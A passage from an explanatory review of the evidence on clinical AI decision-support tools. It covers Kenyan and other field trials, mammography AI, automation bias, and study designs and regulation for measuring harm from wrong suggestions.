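The emergency departments' records show nothing similar. Doctors recorded only one diagnosis at discharge for 79% of patients with the program and 78% without it. Discharge diagnoses leave out possibilities that doctors considered and rejected, so the program may have had more influence than these figures suggest. If the program, which was meant to broaden doctors' thinking, barely affected it, then it also had little chance to do harm.

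Hautz and colleagues give several reasons for the difference between vignettes and practice. In a vignette, only the doctor's reasoning can go wrong, and a list of diseases can correct some of that. In a clinic, doctors also fail to collect relevant information, and the program can't collect it for them. The information arrives in stages, and residents look after several patients at a time and are often interrupted. An emergency consultant also discussed every case with the resident, which probably left fewer mistakes for the program to correct.

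A consultant who can correct a resident's own mistake can also catch one that came from the software, so a trial with this safeguard provides little evidence about harm in a clinic where one person decides alone.

Two earlier randomised trials that Hautz's team cites had similar results. Among 10,663 patients of Belgian general practitioners, software that suggested which laboratory tests to order made no difference to diagnostic error. In a trial with 1,902 outpatients, a general decision-support program did not significantly change the quality of care. Diagnostic quality was not the main outcome of either trial.

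### An LLM in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence on an LLM in ordinary practice comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. Since 2024 the officers have had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that comments on their notes. The first version worked only when officers pressed a button, and they used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024.

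In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of those consultations. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), close to the 8% error rate assumed for the illustrative clinic. In 67 of the 115 (58%), some or all of that advice appeared in the officer's final notes. Officers acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk.

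Many of the cases counted in the 58% were probably not switches from a right answer to a wrong one. When the researchers audited the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were omissions. For example, the LLM endorsed a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down, and the officer kept the existing mistake. This may also help explain why officers seemed to accept bad advice more readily than good. Advice that confirmed their decisions was easy to accept, whereas the useful advice required them to change something.

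Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the advice. If those reviews caught every injury, finding none in 67 cases means the true rate is probably below about 4%, far less than the 35% implied by the studies of diagnostic error in emergency departments. The reviewers had rated two thirds of the harmful recommendations as minor concerns, and many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Some injuries may also have gone unnoticed.

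Penda introduced a second version in January 2025. It runs automatically as the officer fills in the record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer can then ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Physicians read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it. OpenAI, which makes the LLM, funded the study, took part in the analysis and employs several of its authors.

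The benefit depended on managers persuading clinicians to use the tool. During the first month, clinicians who could see the AI's serious ("red") alerts left them unresolved nearly as often as the comparison group, where the software ran but its alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group, compared with 40% in the comparison group. Most vignette participants get much less encouragement to follow the software, and such encouragement would lead clinicians to follow more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice.

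The error rates came entirely from written notes, which the tool also affected. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. Ratings based on written records may therefore overstate the improvement in care, as they may have in the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues.

Korom's team found no significant difference in how patients fared. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. However, fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

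Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group. In the group without AI, it was a young adult with chest pain, for whom the software had produced red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. In the AI group, it was an infant with low blood oxygen, for whom the software had recommended oxygen. The tool was still unreliable at the time, and the clinician may never have seen the alerts. In three other cases, the software failed to warn of a mistake. These reports describe missing or unheeded advice, not wrong advice that a clinician followed, but staff can only report what they notice.

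### The Kenyan randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the same version at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

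The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned visit to a hospital or emergency service, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, the adjusted odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result is also compatible with no effect.

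The most likely reason is that the trial randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics will look worse for reasons unrelated to the software.

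An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 34 of 1,250 (2.7%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of its patients came from the clinic with more failures. Agweyu's team avoided this problem by using a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between individual officers. The estimated effect favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's estimate was very imprecise.

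The trial's article does not discuss the reversal, so this explanation is an inference from how the patients were distributed. Differences between officers could also have contributed, since a few busy officers with many failures can shift a raw total. Either way, the adjusted figure is the better guide. It would be wrong to cite 2.2% against 2.0% as evidence of harm, or 0.77 as evidence of benefit, since the interval around 0.77 includes the possibility of no effect.

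After adjustment, the researchers estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more but were too rare to compare precisely. They affected 14 patients with AI and 17 without (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94), and reviewers attributed none to the software.

A patient's return to a clinic is an ambiguous sign of treatment failure. In the earlier Penda study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably went elsewhere because they wanted an antibiotic. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore increase return visits, and one that encouraged such prescriptions could reduce them. The physicians' panel would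 have removed some of this distortion from the trial, but perhaps not all.

As in the earlier study, notes improved more clearly than outcomes. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis as appropriate when the officer had AI (adjusted odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the trial's senior author Bilal Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering". His colleague Alastair Denniston pointed out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

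### How officers responded to red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had the expert panel rate 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The panel judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. About 4% were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, whereas Jabbour's and Qazi's teams deliberately made 50% of suggestions wrong.

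Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the officers' decision was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Since only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate, at least 674 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel had not objected to. The officers' most common mistake was therefore almost certainly not following good advice closely enough.

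We can't tell from that how an officer responds to a bad alert. If officers followed bad alerts as often as alerts in general, they would fully adopt about 8 of the 42 and partly adopt another 24. The software can also mislead officers without an alert. An alert appears when the LLM flags a possible mistake by the officer, so the 4% figure excludes cases where the LLM wrongly approved the officer's plan. A false green signal could be more dangerous than a bad alert because it gives the officer no reason to reconsider.

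### Trials in which patients did better

Some randomised trials of other kinds of AI found clear benefits. The best evidence is in heart disease and stroke. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 randomised trials up to April 2026. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but that outcome was usually a process measure, such as how long a scan took or how many new diagnoses doctors made. Only three of the 31 (10%) used death, a new vascular event or recurrence of the disease as the main outcome. Only one tested an LLM, and its main outcome was which of two assessments a specialist preferred.

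The largest trial with a major patient outcome involved 21,603 people in China who had just had a stroke caused by a blocked artery. Patients at hospitals with an AI system for stroke care had fewer new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths within three months (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93).

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes another trial, in Taiwan, of software that reads an ECG and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The software sent the responsible physician a report, and a warning if the risk was high. The trial included 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients whose physicians received the reports had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most of the benefit was in patients the software had classed as high risk.

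These results show that software can improve patient outcomes, but neither trial closely resembles a diagnostic vignette experiment. The ECG warning drew attention to a patient who might need more care, without offering a diagnosis that competed with the physician's own. A false warning would usually lead to some extra monitoring or tests. The stroke system was used on patients whose disease was already known. A tool that gives a doctor a diagnosis of pneumonia when the patient has heart failure can do harm in more ways than either of these systems.

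Other trials in the review were less encouraging. A British trial introduced AI stethoscopes in general practices with 1.55 million registered patients, and the rate of new heart failure diagnoses did not rise (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). In a trial of 2,213 people who had ultrasound scans of the heart during stress, researchers could not show that decisions to refer patients for further tests were no worse with AI. This leaves open the possibility that AI made the decisions worse, but does not prove it.

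Ong and colleagues judged only 7 of the 31 trials to have a low risk of bias. A broader review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), includes 54 randomised trials published between 2017 and 2025, but it covers AI of all kinds, including tools for mental health and surgery. No review seems to have counted how many trials of diagnostic AI across all of medicine measured patient outcomes. The closest available figure is the 10% for cardiovascular trials, which may not hold for other specialties.

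### Mammography, twice

Two generations of software for reading mammograms have been through this process, with different results. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first, computer-aided detection, in 1998 after studies in which the software marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, compared 43 US centres, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but radiologists did not find significantly more cancers.

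*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined more than 600,000 later mammograms. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer were lower with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

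These are probably the field results that look most like automation bias. The extra biopsies could come from radiologists acting on false marks, and the missed cancers from radiologists relaxing when the software marked nothing. Neither study was randomised, so centres or radiologists may have differed in other ways when they used the software. Lehman's study appeared 17 years after the software came on the market.

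The second generation uses modern AI, and its strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial with more than 105,000 women in Sweden. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI therefore replaced some human checking as well as giving advice.

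Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported how many women developed an interval cancer, meaning one found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Radiologists could have found many of these cancers earlier, so the rate is a good test of whether AI leads them to miss cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse, and the result narrowly met that standard because the interval's upper limit was an 18% increase. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with no loss of specificity.

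MASAI is consistent with the mammogram experiment that used purported AI advice, because software that is rarely wrong can improve screening even if its errors mislead radiologists as easily as they did in the experiment. The first generation of software shows that the overall effect depends on the product, so we can't assume another product would match MASAI's result.

### How much harm could the trials have missed?

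The confidence intervals show how much worse patients could have done with AI without the trial detecting it. The table converts the ratios into events per 1,000 patients, using the event rate without AI, except for treatment failure in Kenya, where it gives the researchers' own estimate.

| Trial | Outcome | Range compatible with the result, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| DDX-BRO | Any warning sign of a poor diagnosis | 46 fewer to 43 more |
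| Penda Health | Treatment failure | 13 fewer to 1 more |
| Penda Health | Death or hospital admission | 2.6 fewer to 3.4 more |
| MASAI | Interval cancer | 0.6 fewer to 0.3 more |
| ECG warnings in Taiwan | Death within 90 days | 13 fewer to 0.4 fewer |

None of these trials found a large net harm. But their ranges differ enormously, and "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence against harm in DDX-BRO than in MASAI. In the illustrative clinic, 11 wrong switches per 1,000 patients would harm about 4 people, or seriously harm about 0.6 at the lowest published rate. DDX-BRO could not have detected either level of harm. The Kenyan trial's results make 4 extra treatment failures per 1,000 unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed 0.6 extra deaths or hospital admissions per 1,000.

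All of these figures are also net effects, so a trial can find no difference even if wrong suggestions harm some patients, as long as correct ones protect as many others. DDX-BRO and the Kenyan trial may have reached similar results for different reasons. In DDX-BRO, Isabel Pro seems to have changed little of what doctors recorded, so it may have had little effect, good or bad. In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult clearly changed what officers wrote. Those changes may have helped some patients and harmed others, or they may have made little difference because the illnesses were going to clear up anyway.

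The trials also left out some of the patients whom a wrong suggestion could hurt most. DDX-BRO excluded people who arrived with an acute life-threatening condition, and the Kenyan trial excluded those who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. A missed spinal abscess or a heart attack mistaken for indigestion can cause permanent harm within hours. Such cases are rare among the patients who remained, so the trials are better evidence about everyday complaints than about emergencies.

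## How could harm from wrong suggestions be measured in practice?

An ordinary field trial measures the net effect of correct suggestions that helped patients and wrong ones that harmed them. The Kenyan trial's estimate of 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, for example, could mean that the software prevented 5 and caused none, or that it prevented 8 and caused 3. The trial can't separate these possibilities, because a patient who did badly because of a wrong suggestion looks the same in the data as one who would have done badly anyway.

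A hospital deciding whether to buy a finished product may need only the net effect. Anyone who wants to make the product safer, or to predict how its next version will do, needs to know the harm and the benefit separately. If wrong suggestions harm 3 patients in 1,000 and correct ones help 8, a change to the screen design might prevent the harm without losing the benefit.

### How many patients would a trial need?

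Even the net effect is hard to measure when bad outcomes are rare. A standard approximation for the number of patients in each arm is:

n per arm ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here, p is the average rate of the outcome in the two arms and δ is the difference the trial should detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise in treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.2%:

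16 × 0.021 × 0.979 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 82,000 patients per arm

This assumes that patients' results are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this in the Kenyan trial with a design effect of 1.5, which raised the number of patients needed by 50%.

| Change to detect | Patients per arm | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,400 | 3,500 |
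| Treatment failure rises from 2.0% to 2.2% | 82,000 | 123,000 |
| Death or hospital admission rises from 0.37% to 0.43% | 177,000 | 266,000 |

The first row shows the change that the Kenyan trial was designed to detect. The second change is a fifth as large, but detecting it takes about 35 times as many patients, mainly because the formula squares δ. The third corresponds to the lowest estimate of serious harm in the illustrative clinic, 0.6 per 1,000. Simulations after the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

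The software is a small part of a trial's cost. In the Kenyan trial, the LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient, but the trial also needed staff to obtain written consent before each consultation, make the follow-up calls and judge the possible failures. The consent requirement also excluded people whose mental capacity was too impaired to give it, and they may be less able to correct a clinician's mistake. A much larger trial would probably need to take its outcomes from routine records, which miss patients who go elsewhere for care.

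### Models that change before the results appear

The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, enrolling the 247,000 patients needed to detect the rise from 2.0% to 2.2% would take about six years, and few developers would leave a model unchanged for that long. The Kenyan results came out in June 2026, eleven months after enrolment ended, and described a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, so Agweyu's team calls them a "temporal benchmark". Imaging software changes too. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

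Researchers can freeze the version of the AI they test, but the result may then be out of date. If they allow updates during the study, the result is an average over several versions. In either case, they have to ask whether the result would hold for a better model.

A better model makes fewer errors, which lowers e. But clinicians may read its suggestions more often and trust them more, which would raise u and s. If the illustrative clinic's error rate fell from 8% to 4% while its switching rate doubled from 25% to 50%, the number of wrong switches would stay the same. Colleagues might also catch fewer errors if they trusted the same model.

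Greater trust can cancel out an improvement in accuracy only up to a point, because u × s can't exceed 1. In the illustrative clinic, it is 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175. A model that was wrong in less than 1.4% of cases (8% × 0.175) would therefore cause fewer wrong switches even if clinicians read and followed every suggestion, provided that its errors didn't move to cases that clinicians would otherwise get right. With a smaller improvement, wrong switches could still increase. If a trial reports the error rate and the switching rate separately, others can update the error rate for a new model and test whether the switching rate has changed, which they couldn't do from a net effect alone.

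### Recording the diagnosis before and after the advice

Clinicians can write a diagnosis for a real patient, read the AI's suggestion and then write a final diagnosis. The health workers in Nigeria did this with whole treatment plans, although physicians provided the actual care.

The best example from ordinary care is the evaluation of the first version of AI Consult in Kenya, in which Agweyu and colleagues compared clinical officers' notes from before and after they asked for advice. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, only 17 involved an incorrect diagnosis, while 54 involved unsuitable medicines, the most common problem. A study that recorded only diagnoses would therefore have missed much of the potential harm.

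Notes are an incomplete record of what a clinician was thinking. An officer may have already decided on a change but not yet typed it when the advice appeared. In 13 visits, officers introduced a new risk that the reviewers did not attribute to the LLM. Without a comparison group, the reviewers had to judge which changes the LLM had caused. A better version of the study would ask some clinicians to write two diagnoses without advice in between, and subtract their rate of wrong changes from the rate among clinicians who received advice. Even then, committing to a first diagnosis in writing might make clinicians harder to sway than they normally are.

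This design needs far fewer patients than a trial of outcomes. In the illustrative clinic, about 45 of every 1,000 patients have a clinician who first makes the right diagnosis and then reads a wrong suggestion. If clinicians switch in 25% of these cases, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 such cases, or roughly 6,400 patients in all. Expert reviewers would need to examine only the cases where the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the suggestion.

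About 72 of those patients would have a wrong switch. Following them up would show how many came to harm, but not how many would have come to harm after a correct diagnosis.

### Withholding suggestions at random

Researchers could measure harm from wrong suggestions by having the software produce a suggestion for every patient but show it for only half of them, chosen at random. Reviewers would later identify the wrong suggestions in both groups, and researchers would compare what happened to those patients. This comparison excludes the correct suggestions, whose benefits could otherwise mask the harm.

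*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this kind in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit for every arrested person, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of about 1,900 cases. The judge's decisions agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, but the rate of wrong decisions didn't change.

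To measure that rate, the researchers had to solve the selective labels problem. If a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. Similarly, if a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered without one. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the difference in the rate of wrong decisions between the groups, even though the rate in each group remains unknown.

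Suppose that each group has 1,000 patients with a possible infection:

| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, got worse | 30 | 20 |
| Untreated, recovered | 570 | 530 |
| Treated | 400 | 450 |

Doctors who saw the suggestions failed to treat 10 more patients who needed treatment than doctors who didn't see them. They also correctly left 40 more patients untreated. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of patients who didn't need treatment, so the doctors who saw the suggestions must have treated about 40 fewer people unnecessarily. Overall, they made about 30 fewer mistakes. The calculation requires that seeing the suggestion affects the patient only through the doctor's decision. That would not hold if, for example, the doctor read the suggestion aloud and the patient acted on it.

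The Spanish experiment with LLM-simulated patients used the same design for diagnosis, and Penda Health's earlier quality-improvement study also hid the software's alerts from its comparison group. In the later randomised trial, the software was off for the comparison group's officers, but researchers could still run the same model on their notes if its developer kept that version available.

Analysing only the patients with wrong suggestions also reduces the number of patients needed. Suppose that, without advice, clinicians in the illustrative clinic misdiagnose 20% of patients and 35% of misdiagnoses cause some harm, so 7% of patients are harmed. Showing a wrong suggestion would raise this to about 12%. Detecting that difference takes about 550 patients with wrong suggestions in each arm, or about 6,900 patients per arm in total. If researchers analysed everyone together, the harm rate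 would rise from 7.0% to 7.4%, and detecting that would take about 67,000 patients per arm even if the correct suggestions had no effect.

The hardest part is identifying the wrong suggestions fairly. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from the software and never orders the test that would disprove it, the patient's record may seem to confirm the diagnosis. Reviewers would then miss more wrong suggestions in the group whose doctors saw them, and the harm would look smaller than it was. Giving every patient, or a random sample, the same follow-up tests would reduce this bias.

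Clinicians may also remember earlier suggestions when they see a patient without a suggestion. Agweyu's team randomised officers instead of patients partly to avoid this. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend studying another option, switching the software off for planned periods.

### A fault in a child-welfare system

Researchers can sometimes study wrong advice caused by a fault instead of creating it themselves. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, staff began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. A fault fed some wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The county later calculated what the scores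 should have been.

For the highest-risk families, the software marked investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. Staff investigated 66% of cases marked this way but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest.

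Staff seem to have had good reasons. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores received services after the visits, compared with 15% of other investigated families in the same range of displayed scores.

This is encouraging evidence from real, high-stakes work, but 57% is not a switching rate, because staff investigated about 45% of all cases and would have investigated many of the wrongly marked ones without any score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also define a wrong score as one that differs from the corrected score, which is also a prediction. Most of the errors were small, and staff could still hear the caller and look up the original records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. A doctor whose only information is an incomplete note, or who has always worked with AI, might notice fewer errors.

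Hospitals could learn from their own software faults in the same way. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study that found manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. To use a fault as a natural experiment, a hospital needs a record of exactly what the software displayed for each patient. If it keeps only the latest version of the score, it loses the record of the error when someone corrects it.

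### A label in the emergency department

Records of care given without AI can also show how an early suggestion affects real care. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by heart failure patients who were short of breath. Such patients may also have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

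| Adjusted result | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Average time to test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

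Clots were about equally common in the two groups by day 30, but emergency doctors found roughly 1 in 15 of them when the label mentioned heart failure and 1 in 5 when it didn't. The 1 in 15 figure is very uncertain because it is based on only a few patients. If the label caused the difference, doctors who saw the patients later found the missed clots. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delay injured anyone, and a patient who died of an undiagnosed clot would not appear in the last row.

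The nurses didn't assign the labels at random. Patients with the label had more severe heart failure and fewer of the recorded risk factors for clots. The researchers adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same physician, but a nurse may have noticed signs that the data don't include. Patients who told the nurse that their heart failure was back may also have told the doctor. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?—Reply*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed with critics that controlled experiments would be useful.

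Every patient in the study had heart failure, so the label was also accurate and could mislead a doctor only by drawing attention away from a second disease. A hospital could apply the same method to diagnostic AI by comparing patients seen just before and just after a software update changed what doctors saw.

### Actors and planted errors

Researchers can mislead a clinician without endangering a patient by using unannounced standardised patients, who are actors posing as patients. The software shows a wrong suggestion only in the actor's record. Other clinicians see the same actor with a correct suggestion or none. In Bihar, researchers used such actors to assess 340 practitioners, so the method works at a useful scale. Detecting a fall in correct diagnoses from 60% to 48% would take about 280 visits per arm.

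Because actors play the patients, researchers know the right diagnosis in advance, which avoids the main weakness of reviewing records. But an actor can't fake a heart murmur or an abnormal X-ray, and the visit has to end before any risky test or treatment. The method can therefore estimate u, d and s under normal working conditions, but it can't show whether a colleague would have caught the error or whether a patient would have been injured. Clinicians also have to agree in advance to take part, which may make them more careful, and the visits take up appointments that real patients could have used.

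Some airports test staff during live work. The screening software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then displays a message after the screener responds to explain that the image was fake. This lets supervisors continuously measure how many threats their staff miss, even though real weapons are rare. The test also keeps screeners alert.

A hospital could copy this by occasionally showing a wrong diagnosis for a real patient and correcting it once the doctor responds. There is a strong ethical objection, because a false diagnosis could lead a doctor to frighten a patient, give a drug or skip an urgent test before the correction appears, whereas a false weapon only delays a bag for a moment. The wrong diagnosis might also keep influencing the doctor after a prompt correction. False reassurance would be especially dangerous because it could hide a real disease.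 Doctors who knew that some suggestions were fake might also start to ignore correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered a randomised field trial of wrong scores ethically unfeasible even for child-welfare decisions.

Researchers can test wrong suggestions more safely in radiology and pathology, because the reader doesn't meet the patient. They can add old images with known diagnoses to the day's work and attach wrong suggestions to those images only. The breast-screening study that added 50 known cancers to the normal workload shows this is practical, although it didn't include AI advice. As with actors, no real patient depends on the answer, so the method can't measure injuries.

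### What incident reports can show

Hospitals and manufacturers already report accidents involving medical devices, so incident reports are a readily available source of evidence. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Patients were harmed in 16% of the reports, and another 4% were near misses. But 184 of the 266 concerned a single model of mammography machine, and most of its problems were mechanical. Five others involved people whose home ECG device showed a normal rhythm during a heart attack. The device was not designed to detect heart attacks, and at least one person delayed getting help because of the reading.

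Later studies had trouble establishing AI's role. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) judged 108 of 429 reports (25.2%) to be potentially related to AI, and another 148 (34.5%) had too little information to tell. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events for 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. The events involved only 36 of the devices.

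We can't conclude that the other 655 are safe. Cohen (2025) studied about 950 devices and found the FDA's reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. The paper, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, gives the example of a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, many of them due to user mistakes. A popular product can also collect more reports than a dangerous one that few people use.

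Reports are particularly likely to miss automation bias. When a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, the software and the clinician agree, so nothing looks unusual. If the patient later gets worse, the next doctor may see an ordinary misdiagnosis and never learn that software was involved.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that each incident report include the software version, its input and output, what the user did next and how many patients were exposed. With those details, investigators could at least tell whether a wrong suggestion came before the wrong decision. They would still learn only about the errors that somebody noticed, so the reports are better for discovering how harm happens than for estimating how often it does.

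### Testing the same clinicians on paper and at work

None of these designs shows directly whether vignette results predict behaviour in the clinic. To find that out, researchers need to test the same clinicians in both settings. The studies of French obstetricians and Dutch general practitioners did this, but without AI advice.

A trial that randomly hides AI suggestions from clinicians could measure how much wrong suggestions lower accuracy in the clinic. Researchers would then turn the cases with wrong suggestions into vignettes, give each clinician cases that colleagues had treated, and again hide half of the suggestions. If wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 12 points in the clinic and 20 points in the vignettes, the vignettes would have overstated the effect by two thirds. Running the trial first would prevent the vignettes from alerting clinicians to the errors.

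Each clinician would see too few wrong suggestions to allow a comparison of individual results. Group averages could still be informative, but a ratio from one specialty and one tool might not apply to other specialties or tools.

### What guidance and regulators ask for

Current guidance encourages researchers to study how people use AI but does not prescribe a study design. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early studies of decision-support software in live care. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, lists DECIDE-AI's four main concerns as clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The DECIDE-AI checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, calls for a description of the intended users, how the software fits into care and its potential effect on patient outcomes.

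Two other guidelines cover later trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a trial's protocol should describe the planned system and workflow under SPIRIT-AI, and its final report should analyze error cases under CONSORT-AI. A list of the software's errors doesn't show how clinicians responded to them, so a trial could meet the CONSORT-AI recommendation on error cases without reporting a switching rate.

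Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. An X-ray classifier like the one in Jabbour's experiment is therefore still a device, but an LLM that comments on written notes may not be. The FDA revised its interpretation of that law in January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment.

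*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner said it was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". On the same day, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues key guidance updates for digital health and wellness*.

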